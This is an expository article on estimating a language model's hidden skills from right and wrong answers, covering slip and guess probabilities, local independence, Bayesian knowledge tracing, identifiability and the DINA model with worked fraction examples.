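# Inferring a language model's latent capability from item-level responses

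## From right and wrong answers to a hidden skill

Latent-capability inference uses scored answers to estimate a skill that nobody can observe directly. Its methods come from psychometrics, the statistics of mental and educational testing. Psychometricians trace them to Charles Spearman's 1904 work on intelligence tests. Evaluators now apply the same methods to language models.

Suppose a language model attempts ten problems on adding fractions and gets eight right. Several different kinds of model could have earned that 80%. One knows how to add fractions but made two careless errors. Another has no method and guessed well on multiple-choice questions. A third can add fractions only when the denominators match, which they did in eight of the ten problems. To predict how the model will do on an eleventh problem, or on a tax form, an evaluator needs to know which kind of model it is.

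### The terms

An item is one test question or task with a scored answer. A respondent is whatever answers the items, here usually one language model with fixed settings. The settings are part of the definition because changing the instructions or sampling method can change the answers. For tests in which a model browses the web or repairs software, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, defines the respondent as the model together with its scaffold. The scaffold is the surrounding program that manages the model's tools and its recovery from errors. Ability estimates from these tests therefore partly reflect the scaffold.

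Scores go into a response matrix, a table with one row per respondent and one column per item. The fraction test yields a single row of eight ones and two zeros. Published matrices are much larger. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter lists one with 134 model-and-scaffold pairs and 500 software repair tasks. Some cells can also be empty. In LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems that grows over time, 88.8% of the cells are filled because older models never attempted the later problems. The gaps are not random, since newer models tend to be more capable.

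A latent capability is the unobserved skill or ability that a statistical model infers from the responses. In the simplest case it takes two values, has the skill or lacks it, and psychometricians then speak of a mastery state. Two probabilities connect the mastery state to an answer. The slip probability, *s*, is the chance of a wrong answer from a respondent that has the skill. The guess probability, *g*, is the chance of a right answer from a respondent that lacks it. So:

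P(right answer | has the skill) = 1 − *s*

P(right answer | lacks the skill) = *g*

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, give this rule as one of several rival theories of what a test score means. They illustrate it with the item 3 + 4 − 1, which requires both addition and subtraction. A respondent with both skills fails the item with probability *s*, and one that lacks at least one of them solves it with probability *g*. The names "slip" and "guess" are a little misleading, because a guess is any success without the required skills, including one from a shortcut or a memorised answer, and a slip is any failure despite having them, such as a correct sum in a format that the scoring program rejects.

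### Three things an evaluator might be estimating

The 80% can stand for the success rate on these ten items, the expected success rate on similar items, or a skill that explains both. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. If the model would solve the same eight problems and fail the same two on every attempt, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, with no uncertainty. But if the ten problems are a random draw from a large pool, a standard 95% interval (Wilson's formula) for its generalized accuracy runs from about 49% to 94%. Larger tests narrow this interval slowly. Laurence Aitchison and Desi Ivanova, in a research proposal on the funding site Manifund, put the uncertainty around a score of 80% at roughly 8 percentage points either way for 100 questions and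 1 point for 10,000. NIST analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks and found pairs that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

Both accuracies are average success rates, and an evaluator can estimate them without assuming anything about how the model arrives at its answers. A skill cannot be observed directly in any answer, so to infer it the evaluator has to specify how often a respondent with the skill would fail and how often one without it would succeed. The conclusion can depend on those two numbers.

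If the slip probability is 10% and the guess probability is 25%, as for a question with four options, a model with the skill should solve about nine problems in ten, and a model without it two or three. If the answers are also independent, a model with the skill gets exactly eight right 19% of the time and a model without it 0.04% of the time, so a score of eight is strong evidence of the skill. But the wrong options may be so implausible that a model that doesn't understand fractions can eliminate most of them, raising the guess probability to 60%. With a slip probability of 5%, a model with the skill then gets exactly eight right 7% of the time and a model without it 12% of the time, so the same score is weak evidence against the skill.

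The same effect appears in real data. Jo and Wilson tested seven open models on eight tasks and analysed the answers under several theories. One model had the same accuracy on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, but a lower estimated ability on the sarcasm task, because the sarcasm questions were easier and correct answers to them counted for less. Jo and Wilson also compared two theories that infer separate skills, although accuracy scores cannot establish which is right. Under one, poor results in movie recommendation could only reflect weak social reasoning. Under the other, they could also reflect a lack of world knowledge, and the estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher.

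The pattern of failures carries some information that is lost in the average. NIST compared two sets of puzzles on which the tested models averaged about 83%. One set consists of word problems about a small table of data, and the other asks whether an argument is logically valid. Compared with the logic problems, the models' results on the table problems varied less between attempts at the same problem and more from one problem to another. A failure on a table problem therefore looks more like something the model reliably cannot do, and a failure on a logic problem looks more like a lapse. An evaluator can see this difference only by asking the same question more than once.

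### Is the hidden skill a real property?

On one view, a hidden skill is a real property of a model, as fragility is a real property of a wine glass. A glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if struck hard enough, even if nothing ever strikes it. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue that capabilities are dispositions of this kind, facts about what a system would do under given conditions, with a basis in the system that helps to cause the behaviour. Philosophers have often analysed human ability similarly, as what a person would achieve if they tried. On this view, a model that refuses a fraction problem gives little evidence about whether it can add fractions.

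An evaluator measures a disposition by varying the conditions that affect success. For arithmetic, Voudouris and colleagues suggest the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the complexity of the carrying. The evaluator chooses these features before the test, holds the system constant and maps how the chance of success changes as they vary. For fractions, the result would be a curve showing success falling as the denominators grow, instead of the single figure of 80%. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives a compatible definition of a capability as a latent property that explains and predicts success across tasks, where having more of it always improves the outcome.

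The deflationary view is that a latent variable only summarises correlations. Some respondents do well on many of the same items, and a statistical model compresses that pattern into one number per respondent. On this view, the number refers to nothing else. The older philosophical form of this position is operationalism, which Peterson's *Methodological empiricism* describes as the thesis that latent traits exist only through the equations that define them. A related alternative is the network approach that *Modeling Psychological Attributes in Psychology* discusses. It treats an attribute as a system of observable components that affect one another, so they can rise and fall together without a hidden cause.

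Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that using latent variable models is hard to justify without realism. Their position is appealing partly because an estimate has to be an estimate of something. If "fraction skill" were just a name for a weighted sum of ten answers, the sum could not misstate it, and "failed despite having the skill" would be hard to make sense of. The choice of statistical method also matters. Borsboom (2006) points out that principal component analysis, a common way of compressing many scores into a few, builds its components out of the scores. Components built this way cannot have caused the scores.

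But a good fit does not show that the latent variable is real. Borsboom and colleagues themselves stress that a latent variable model will fit whenever the observed scores have the pattern it predicts, and that many different mechanisms can produce the same scores. They also hold that the standard model explains differences between people but almost nothing about the processes inside any one person.

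Work on language models gives the deflationary view some support. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted latent factors to a large public collection of benchmark results and found that the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model size. Size is a real property, but an evaluator might have taken the factor to measure reasoning ability. Kearns then built a model in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, allowing for measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared, and the new estimates predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than estimates from a rival method based on scaling laws. These findings are a reason to distrust latent variables taken directly from correlations, but hardly a reason to think that there are no capabilities to find.

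Voudouris and colleagues make a similar distinction. They object to latent variables that come with no independent account of what makes an item hard. Without one, difficulty is defined by what the tested systems fail at and ability by what predicts their success, which is circular. The estimates also change when the evaluator adds stronger systems to the comparison, although one system's skill cannot depend on which others took the test. They compare benchmark scores to dipping eight improvised indicators, including a piece of chocolate and someone's hand, in a cup of tea, finding that five react, and reporting a temperature of 62.5%.

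The remedy they propose is difficult, and they admit that there is no mature theory yet of which features make a problem hard for a language model. NIST's results suggest that human judgement is a poor substitute for such a theory. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 models.

The mathematics of a slip-and-guess model is the same whether we treat the hidden skill as a summary of correlations or as a disposition. A summary of correlations supports predictions about similar items and similar respondents, but a claim that fraction skill is a disposition also covers longer problems and unfamiliar settings. That claim needs evidence from tests that varied problem length and setting.

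### Local independence

To combine ten answers into one judgement, these models need a further assumption. Write θ for the latent capability, and let *y*₁ to *y*₁₀ be the answers, each 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Local independence states that

P(*y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*₁₀ | θ) = P(*y*₁ | θ) × P(*y*₂ | θ) × … × P(*y*₁₀ | θ)

For a given skill level, the probability of the whole response pattern is the product of the probabilities of the individual responses, because knowing one response doesn't help predict another once the skill is fixed.

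Answers to different problems are still correlated. Across a hundred language models, those that solve the first fraction problem will tend to solve the second, because some models have the skill and others lack it. Aitchison and Ivanova treat this correlation as the key signal for inferring capabilities. Local independence is the further assumption that the skill accounts for *all* of the correlation, so among models that have the skill, those that slipped on the first problem are no more likely than the rest to slip on the second.

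Evidence accumulates fast because it multiplies across items. With the earlier slip probability of 10% and guess probability of 25%, a right answer is 3.6 times as probable from a model with the skill as from a model without it (0.90 against 0.25). A wrong answer is 7.5 times as probable from a model without the skill (0.75 against 0.10). Eight right answers multiply to a factor of about 28,000 in favour of the skill, and two wrong ones cut that to about 500. The evaluator then multiplies their prior odds by this factor, following Bayes' rule. With a hundred items and the same 80% score, the factor would be around 10²⁷.

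Multiplying the factors for dependent answers can overstate the evidence. Suppose the ten problems were five problems, each printed twice, and the model always repeated its first answer. The model would then have four independent successes and one independent failure, which give a factor of about 22. An evaluator who multiplied all ten would report 500. The error grows with the length of the test. For a hundred items in duplicate pairs, the correct factor is the square root of the reported one, so a reported 10²⁷ should be between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴.

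### Four kinds of repetition

Few tests contain literal duplicates, but every test repeats something. What the answers share, apart from the skill, depends on what the evaluator repeats.

| What the evaluator repeats | Example | What the answers share besides the skill |
|---|---|---|
| New items on the same skill | 1/2 + 1/3, then 2/5 + 1/4 | Smaller sub-skills, the answer format, the item writer's style |
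| The same item reworded | "Add 1/2 and 1/3", then a story about two part-filled jugs | The numbers, the solution, any memory of that problem |
| The same prompt sampled again | "Add 1/2 and 1/3", twenty times in separate sessions | Everything except the random choices made in generating the text |
| Successive items in one conversation | Ten problems in a single chat | The earlier questions and answers, which become part of the later input |

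Each makes local independence less plausible in a different way. Jo and Wilson argue that the assumption is somewhat reasonable for people but that current AI systems violate it systematically, because wording, settings and conversational context shift their performance in ways that do not behave like random noise. Even a test made entirely of new items can have this problem, because the same people or procedure write all the questions, usually in only one version each. A model that handles their phrasing badly may lose marks throughout the test.

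Psychometricians have long defined the chance that a person answers an item correctly by imagining the person taking it repeatedly, with brainwashing in between to remove the memory of earlier attempts. Borsboom and colleagues note that nobody can test what would happen. An evaluator can come very close to this procedure with a language model, because a new session with the same weights and settings has no record of the last. Twenty such runs show how reliably the model solves 1/2 + 1/3, but not how it would do on 2/5 + 1/4.

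In a single conversation, by contrast, the model can see its earlier attempts, so it can copy a mistaken rule from its second answer into its third. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter points out that in interactive tasks, such as operating a website, the difficulty of an item can also depend on what the model did earlier.

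## Knowledge tracing: a hidden Markov model with slip and guess

A student who works through ten fraction problems may learn to add fractions in the process. Bayesian knowledge tracing estimates, after each answer, the probability that the student now has the skill. Besides slip and guess, it includes a probability of learning the skill between one problem and the next. The teaching notes *KT Learning Lab 1* call it still the most widely used knowledge tracing algorithm at scale. A language model usually learns nothing from one test item to the next, so much of the method, including the learning probability, is unnecessary for evaluating one.

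### A tutor for programming students

*Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) describes software that taught university students to write short Lisp programs. The tutor contained several hundred programming rules, such as how to extract an element from a list, and could use them to solve each exercise alongside the student. For each rule, it estimated the probability that the student had learned it, and it updated that estimate whenever an exercise called for the rule. After the required exercises in a section, the tutor set extra ones until the estimate for every rule had reached 0.95. The calculation was a variation on one that Richard Atkinson described in 1972.

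Each rule is either learned or unlearned. A student can pass from the unlearned to the learned state at any opportunity to use the rule, and never passes back. Four numbers describe the process:

| Parameter | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Initial mastery | *p*₀ | Probability that the student knows the rule before first using it in an exercise |
| Learning | *t* | Probability that a student who doesn't know the rule learns it at one opportunity to use it |
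| Slip | *s* | Probability of an error from a student who knows the rule |
| Guess | *g* | Probability of a right answer from a student who doesn't know the rule |

This is a hidden Markov model, a model in which an unseen state changes step by step and each observation depends only on the current state. Here there are two states and two possible observations, right and wrong. Write *L*ᵢ for the student's state at problem *i* and *y*ᵢ for the answer. Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, give the probability of a whole history as

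P(*L*₁ … *L*ₙ, *y*₁ … *y*ₙ) = P(*L*₁) × ∏ P(*L*ᵢ | *L*ᵢ₋₁) × ∏ P(*y*ᵢ | *L*ᵢ)

The last product expresses local independence, which now holds given the student's state at each problem. The middle product adds the assumption that each state depends only on the previous one, so a student who has been stuck for ten problems is as likely to learn from the eleventh as a student who has just started.

### Updating the estimate

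Let *p* be the current probability of mastery. A right answer can come about in two ways. Either the student has the skill and doesn't slip, which has probability *p*(1 − *s*), or the student lacks it and guesses, which has probability (1 − *p*)*g*. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of mastery is the first of these as a share of the total:

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*]  after a right answer

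A wrong answer comes from a slip or from a student who lacks the skill and fails to guess:

*p*′ = *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)]  after a wrong answer

Then comes the learning step. The student has the skill at the next problem either by having it already or by having just learned it:

*p*(next) = *p*′ + (1 − *p*′)*t*

The predicted chance of success on that next problem is *p*(next)(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*(next))*g*.

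*KT Learning Lab 1* works through an example with probabilities of 0.4 for initial mastery, 0.1 for learning, 0.3 for slip and 0.2 for guess. The student gets the first problem wrong, which lowers the estimated probability of mastery from 0.40 to 0.20, and the learning step then raises it to 0.28. A right answer on the second problem raises it to 0.58, and the learning step raises it again to 0.62.

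The two Bayesian updates are simpler in odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). A right answer multiplies the odds of mastery by (1 − *s*)/*g* and a wrong one by *s*/(1 − *g*). Take initial mastery 0.5, guess 0.25, slip 0.1 and no learning:

| Answer | Multiply the odds by | Odds of mastery | Probability of mastery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 | 0.50 |
| Right | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.78 |
| Right | 3.6 | 12.96 | 0.93 |
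| Wrong | 0.133 | 1.73 | 0.63 |

One wrong answer nearly offsets the evidence from two right ones. For eight right answers and two wrong ones, the factor of about 500 from the earlier fraction test gives a probability of 0.998 that the model has the skill.

The order of the answers matters only if learning is possible, since without learning the result is a product that is the same in any order. If *t* is 0.1, the sequence right, right, wrong ends at 0.72, while wrong, right, right ends at 0.82, because an early failure followed by successes suggests recent learning.

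The learning step also keeps the estimate from falling to zero. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model* (van de Sande, 2013) shows that an unbroken run of wrong answers drives it towards a floor of (1 − *g*)*t* / (1 − *g* − *s*), which is 0.115 in the example with *t* = 0.1. This makes sense for a student, who may have learned something from the last problem, but it is an error for a language model that cannot learn during the test. Even after a thousand wrong answers in a row, the estimated probability that the language model has the skill would still be 11.5%.

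### With frozen weights, only two classes remain

Suppose an evaluator leaves a language model's weights unchanged throughout a test and starts a new session for every item. Nothing from the first item can reach the second, so the learning probability is zero, and so is any probability of forgetting. The state at the first item is also the state at the last. In the formula for the whole history, each term P(*L*ᵢ | *L*ᵢ₋₁) equals 1 if the state stays the same and 0 if it changes, and the Markov chain drops out. For a given sequence with *k* right answers out of *n*, this leaves

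P(answers) = *p*₀ (1 − *s*)ᵏ *s*ⁿ⁻ᵏ + (1 − *p*₀) *g*ᵏ (1 − *g*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Statisticians call this a two-class mixture. Each respondent either has the skill or lacks it, and within each class, answers are independent and equally likely to be correct. The number of correct answers therefore contains all the information about a respondent's class. Khajah, in *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery*, distinguishes estimates of a student's state that use only earlier answers from estimates that also use later ones. Both are useful in a tutor, but the mixture has only one state to estimate for each respondent, and every answer counts equally toward that estimate.

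The 0.998 from the ten-response example therefore applies directly to a frozen language model, provided that the remaining assumptions hold. One of them is that the items are interchangeable. *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024) points out that knowledge tracing gives all items on a skill the same probability of a right answer. If a language model can add fractions only when the denominators match, as they did in eight of the ten problems, the mixture still gives it a 0.998 probability of mastery and predicts success on about 90% of further problems, whatever their denominators. Its actual success rate would be close to 100% on problems with matching denominators and close to zero on the rest. More items of the same mix would not correct the mistake, so the evaluator would have to look at which items the model failed.

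Corbett and Anderson ran into a similar problem with human students. Beginners could extract elements from a simple list using what they knew about everyday lists, without understanding that Lisp lists can contain other lists. A revised tutor used separate rules for simple and nested lists.

Corbett and Anderson's results also show how much the model's accuracy depends on whether rules share parameters. The tutor first used the same four values for every rule, and its predictions correlated with students' actual accuracy at 0.47 across 158 programming steps. When they refitted the data with separate values for each rule, the correlation rose to 0.85, partly because they fitted and tested the model on the same answers. The next study was a fairer test. In it, 25 students used a revised tutor with parameters from the earlier data, and the correlation was 0.71 across 203 steps.

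The tutor did less well at bringing everyone to the same level. Students who needed more exercises to reach mastery scored lower on a later quiz, with a correlation of −0.44. If they had all reached mastery, the number of exercises should not have predicted their scores. Some correlation was to be expected, because the quiz used a different programming environment and study habits may have played a part. Corbett and Anderson also suspected that the model's parameters contributed, since these varied between rules but not between students. In separate fits, students who did well on the quiz had higher parameters for initial mastery and learning. Shared values would then make the tutor underestimate strong students and overestimate weak ones.

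Pooling language models carries the same risk. A small model and a large one may both be able to add fractions but slip at very different rates. Standard knowledge tracing also treats each skill separately, so a language model that has passed forty arithmetic skills starts the forty-first at the same *p*₀ as a model that has failed them all.

### Why one respondent cannot reveal slip and guess

The calculations above took slip and guess as known. In practice we have to estimate them, and a single frozen model's answers to items on a single skill are not enough. A student using a tutoring system may answer some problems before learning the skill and others after, so one sequence can contain evidence about both rates. A frozen model's hidden state does not change, so its answers are evidence only about the slip probability if it has the skill, or only about the guess probability if it lacks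 it. A success rate of 80% over a thousand fraction problems fits a model that has the skill and slips 20% of the time just as well as a model that lacks the skill and guesses correctly 80% of the time. Another thousand problems would make the 80% more precise without favouring either explanation.

The evaluator therefore needs many models or many skills. Even with many models, two interchangeable items are too few to estimate the mixture's three unknowns, *p*₀, *s* and *g*, because the results supply only two independent figures, such as the share of models with both right and the share with both wrong. Suppose half of a large population has the skill, with slip 0.10 and guess 0.25. On average, 43.6% of the models get both items right and 28.6% get both wrong. A population in which 60% have the skill, with slip 0.16 and guess 0.18, produces nearly the same figures.

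A third item separates the two populations in principle, but the gap is small. All three answers are right for 37.2% of models in the first population and 35.8% in the second, so an evaluator would need several thousand independent models to detect the difference. Longer tests help far more. On ten items, 17% of the first population and 11% of the second get full marks, and an evaluator could begin to see the difference with about a hundred models.

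For tutoring software, *KT Learning Lab 1* reports a large simulation study by Slater and Baker on how much data knowledge tracing needs. If learning is slow, as few as 25 students with three problems each can be enough to estimate when a student has mastered a skill, to within two or three problems. Drawing conclusions about the model's parameters takes around 250 students with six problems each. By comparison, Jo and Wilson tested seven language models, and NIST tested 22.

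The alternative is to test one model on many skills, say fifty with ten items each. Then *p*₀ is the share of skills that the model has. This requires slip and guess to be the same for all fifty skills. Corbett and Anderson's increase from 0.47 to 0.85 after letting them vary by rule is a reason to doubt this, although the refit also let initial mastery and learning vary.

### Keeping the labels the right way round

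A right answer is evidence of mastery only if respondents with the skill answer correctly more often than those without it, that is, if 1 − *s* > *g*, or equivalently *s* + *g* < 1. If *s* + *g* > 1, the factor (1 − *s*)/*g* is below 1 and every right answer lowers the estimate of mastery.

In the two-class mixture, the constraint *s* + *g* < 1 only fixes the labels. If half the population has the skill, a slip of 0.10 and a guess of 0.25 give the same predictions as a slip of 0.75 and a guess of 0.90, with the class labels swapped. When the model includes learning, swapping the labels changes the predictions, because students can move from the unlearned state to the learned state but not back. A fit with *s* + *g* > 1 then describes students who get worse with practice. van de Sande also derived an upper limit on the learning rate, *t* < 1 − *s*/(1 − *g*). Above this limit, the estimated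 probability that a student has the skill rises even after a wrong answer, because the learning step outweighs the evidence from that answer.

Researchers have disagreed about how tightly to limit slip and guess. *KT Learning Lab 1* lists three positions. Joseph Beck requires only that the two add up to less than 1. Baker, Corbett and Aleven (2008) require each to be below 0.5, because above that level a student who knows the skill would usually answer wrongly, or one who doesn't would usually answer correctly. Corbett and Anderson limited guess to 0.3 and slip to 0.1, based partly on what they thought probable.

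The looser rule is useful in practice because guess rates can exceed 0.5. Beck worked with a reading tutor whose speech recogniser often accepted misread words, so children "guessed" right more than half the time. Language model tests can have the same problem when the wrong options are easy to eliminate. If the guess rate were capped at 0.5, the fit would have to account for the extra successes in some other way, for example by putting more models in the class that has the skill.

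### Can different parameters fit the same data?

Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, argued that performance data alone are not enough to determine what students know. They gave three sets of parameters that produce the same average performance curve but very different estimates of knowledge. The last two columns of the table below follow from their parameters.

| Parameter set | Initial mastery | Learning | Guess | Slip | Right on problem 1 | Right on problem 2, if right on problem 1 |
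|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 53% | 95% |
| Guess | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 53% | 74% |
| Reading Tutor | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 53% | 58% |

Under the first set, more than half of the students know the skill at the start, while under the third almost none do. A student would need 24 practice opportunities to reach mastery under the first set and 32 under the third. Beck and Chang concluded that there is no statistical reason to prefer any of the three sets.

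The last column shows what is wrong with that conclusion. The sets agree on how many students get each problem right but disagree sharply about whether the *same* students keep getting them right. Van de Sande traced the ambiguity to the averaging. Counting the first problem as *j* = 0, the average success rate on problem *j* is

1 − *s* − (1 − *s* − *g*)(1 − *p*₀)(1 − *t*)ʲ

Initial mastery and guess appear only in the product (1 − *s* − *g*)(1 − *p*₀), which is about 0.42 in all three sets, so a higher guess probability can offset lower initial mastery. Each student's sequence of answers contains more information, and all four parameters affect it separately as long as there are both right and wrong answers. *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2017) also shows, using an existing result on hidden Markov models, that knowledge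 tracing is identifiable under mild conditions.

Averaging loses even more information when the language model is frozen. With no learning, the average curve is flat and reduces to one number, *p*₀(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*₀)*g*, which is the mean accuracy. A leaderboard that publishes only averages therefore omits all the information that could separate slip from guess.

Van de Sande, like Doroudi and Brunskill, is right about the mathematics, but identifiability guarantees the correct answer only with unlimited data and a true model. Beck and Chang's real data show how poor the estimates can be when those conditions don't hold. They used records from 360 children who read about 1.95 million words aloud, and treated each of 3,532 words as a skill. They fitted the model to the sequences of answers, not to the average curve. For three words chosen at random from different levels of data coverage,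 the standard fit implied that a child would need 302 exposures to master "bought", 5,306 for "Rome" and 22,313 for "twist".

Beck and Chang then added prior distributions, which describe what parameter values are plausible before fitting, and the figures fell to 24, 16 and 15. Predictions of new answers barely improved. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well predictions separate right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance), rose from 0.614 to 0.620. It was more informative to compare the estimates with word frequency in ordinary English, which was not used in the fitting. Children should start out knowing common words better than rare ones, and frequency explained 16% of the variation in estimated initial mastery with the priors, against 1% without. So two fits can predict answers almost equally well while one gives absurd estimates of learning, and outside evidence may be needed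 to tell which.

Doroudi and Brunskill attribute some bad fits instead to using the wrong model of learning. When they fitted knowledge tracing to data they had generated from other models of how students learn, the best-fitting parameters could contradict the meanings of "slip" and "guess".

The two-class mixture can also fit well, with reasonable parameters, when the two classes don't exist. Suppose language models' success rates on a skill are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. On a three-item test, the results would be exactly those of a population in which half the models have the skill and slip and guess are both 0.21. A ten-item test could reveal the mistake. The evenly spread population would produce every score from 0 to 10 equally often, about 9% of the time each, but the two-class model with those parameters predicts a score of five only 3% of the time.

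### Estimating the parameters with their uncertainty

Most software for knowledge tracing uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the hidden states and re-estimating the parameters. It returns one value for each parameter, but it can produce several viable sets of values, as Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro (2024) note in *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles*. StanBKT, the Python package that Pradhan and colleagues released in 2026, instead estimates a probability distribution for each parameter. These distributions will be wide if the data barely distinguish a high guess probability from high initial mastery. The package lets users supply priors, but its developers thought that priors alone might not prevent degenerate fits, so it also caps slip and guess at 0.5.

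Pradhan and colleagues tested the package on simulated answers with known parameters. They generated 100 students with 30 problems each and kept 80% of the answers. They estimated initial mastery at 0.45 (true value 0.40), learning at 0.047 (0.04) and guess at 0.091 (0.10), all within about one standard deviation of the true values. Their estimates of slip, 0.036 (0.05), and forgetting, which this version of the model allows, 0.022 (0.01), were off by more than two standard deviations. One possible explanation is that a wrong answer from a student who had the skill can count as either a slip or a sign of forgetting, so overestimating one goes with underestimating the other. They simulated only one data set, so the result doesn't establish how often this happens.

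That particular trade-off disappears for a frozen language model. StanBKT lets users fix any parameter, and with learning and forgetting fixed at zero, it fits the two-class mixture. It can also give groups of respondents their own parameters while pulling those parameters towards a common average. An evaluator could use this to let families of language models differ in slip and guess without estimating each family independently.

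### When a language model does learn

The learning step has a counterpart in language model training, during which developers save successive versions of a model, called checkpoints. An evaluator could test every checkpoint on the same skill and treat the results as one sequence, allowing for forgetting because further training can also remove a skill. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) applies a hidden Markov model to training runs and assigns each checkpoint to one of several discrete states. Its observations are metrics computed from the network's weights, not right and wrong answers, so it has no slip or guess parameters.

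A model with frozen weights can also pick up a task from worked examples in its prompt. Each example would then be an opportunity to learn, and the earlier items in a long conversation may work the same way.

Agents that keep a memory between tasks are perhaps the closest match to a student. *Homer* (2026) presents an agent that answers questions about long videos and, after every 64 questions, adds what worked and what failed to a library of retrieval skills. The agent's accuracy on a full benchmark was 30.6% with the library and 27.4% without it. The gap widened in the second half, and the underlying language model was not retrained.

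Standard knowledge tracing would need two changes to describe this agent. It would have to allow learning only between batches, not after every question. It would also have to let learning differ by question type, because the skills the agent collected for general-knowledge questions did worse than the baseline, and the system automatically banned them. The overall gain of 3.2 percentage points could come from new skills or from fewer slips on skills the agent already had. To separate the two, an evaluator would need the individual answers, grouped by skill and in the order the agent gave them.

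### Published uses with language models

No published work appears to fit the four-parameter model to a language model's own responses. The nearest case is *BEAGLE* (2026), in which a language model agent imitates a student learning to program. A grading program checks the agent's code, and knowledge tracing turns each verdict into an estimate of mastery. The system then inserts the label "unknown", "partial" or "mastered" into the agent's prompt. *BEAGLE* takes its parameters from earlier work on tutoring, with initial mastery at 0.10, learning at 0.25, slip at 0.05 and guess at 0.20.

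With these values, a *wrong* first answer raises the estimate from 0.10 to about 0.26. The failure cuts it to 0.007, but the learning step more than makes up for that. Two right answers in a row are enough for the "mastered" label. This may be a reasonable way to imitate a beginner who learns quickly, but it would be a very inaccurate measurement of the language model behind the agent, which could probably write the code from the start. The estimates also feed back into the prompt, so they influence the answers they are supposed to explain.

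A language model given a mastery label in its prompt may not behave accordingly either. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *StudentSim* that language models do not reliably act in line with even a precise description of a student's knowledge. They trained a separate simulator on each student's records. In chess, the simulators scored 0.51 for predicting a player's moves, compared with 0.23 for GPT-5.4 when it was instructed to act as the player.

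Most other work that combines knowledge tracing and language models also concerns human students. In *A Systematic Review of Knowledge Tracing and Large Language Models in Education* (2024), language models serve as personalised tutors or help recommend what a student should study next. *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (2026) reports that specialised knowledge tracing models predicted students' answers better than language models did.

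*Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies slip and guess to language models without the learning step. In its model, every respondent has a fixed set of skills, an item may require several skills at once, and each item has its own slip and guess probabilities. With a single skill and the same slip and guess for every item, this model reduces to the two-class mixture.

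## Diagnosing separate skills on competition mathematics

The two-class mixture gives each respondent a single skill and treats all items as interchangeable. Neither assumption suits competition mathematics, where one problem may need modular arithmetic and another both geometry and equation solving. In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, Jia Liu, Zhiyu Xu and Yuqi Gu fitted a slip-and-guess model with 28 separate skills to the answers of 2,765 language models on 903 problems from Level 5, the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. The repeated measurements of a skill come from different problems that require it.

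### The DINA model

Psychometricians call the model DINA, for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". Each respondent has a skill profile, a list with a one for each skill it has and a zero for each it lacks. The Q-matrix has one row per item and one column per skill, with a one wherever the item requires the skill. The "and" means that a respondent needs every skill the item requires. Having two of three required skills is no better than having none, and other skills make no difference.

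Write αᵢₖ for the entry of respondent *i* on skill *k*, and qⱼₖ for the Q-matrix entry of item *j* on that skill. The rule is then a product over the skills:

ηᵢⱼ = ∏ₖ αᵢₖ^(qⱼₖ)

This equals 1 if the respondent has every required skill and 0 otherwise. Each item has its own slip *s*ⱼ and guess *g*ⱼ, which supply the noise:

P(right answer) = (1 − *s*ⱼ)^(ηᵢⱼ) × *g*ⱼ^(1 − ηᵢⱼ)

So the chance of a right answer is 1 − *s*ⱼ for a respondent with all the required skills and *g*ⱼ for everyone else. DINA also assumes local independence, this time conditional on the respondent's whole skill profile.

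Take two skills, adding numerators (A) and finding a common denominator (B), and three items:

| Item | Needs A | Needs B | Slip | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 + 2/5 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Lowest common denominator of 1/2 and 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 + 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

There are four possible profiles, each with its own chances of success:

| Profile | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
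|---|---|---|---|
| Neither skill | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| A only | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| B only | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Suppose a language model gets the first item right and the other two wrong. A model with only skill A would produce this pattern with probability 0.95 × 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.64. The probabilities under the other three profiles are 0.135, 0.018 and 0.019. If all four profiles were equally probable beforehand, the probability that the model has skill A is now 0.81, and the probability that it has skill B is 0.05.

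If the model also gets the second item right, the answers are much harder to interpret, because three explanations each require just one slip or lucky guess. The model may have both skills and have slipped on the last item (probability 0.29), have only skill A and have guessed the item that tests B (0.36), or have only skill B and have guessed the item that tests A (0.27). We would need more items to decide between them.

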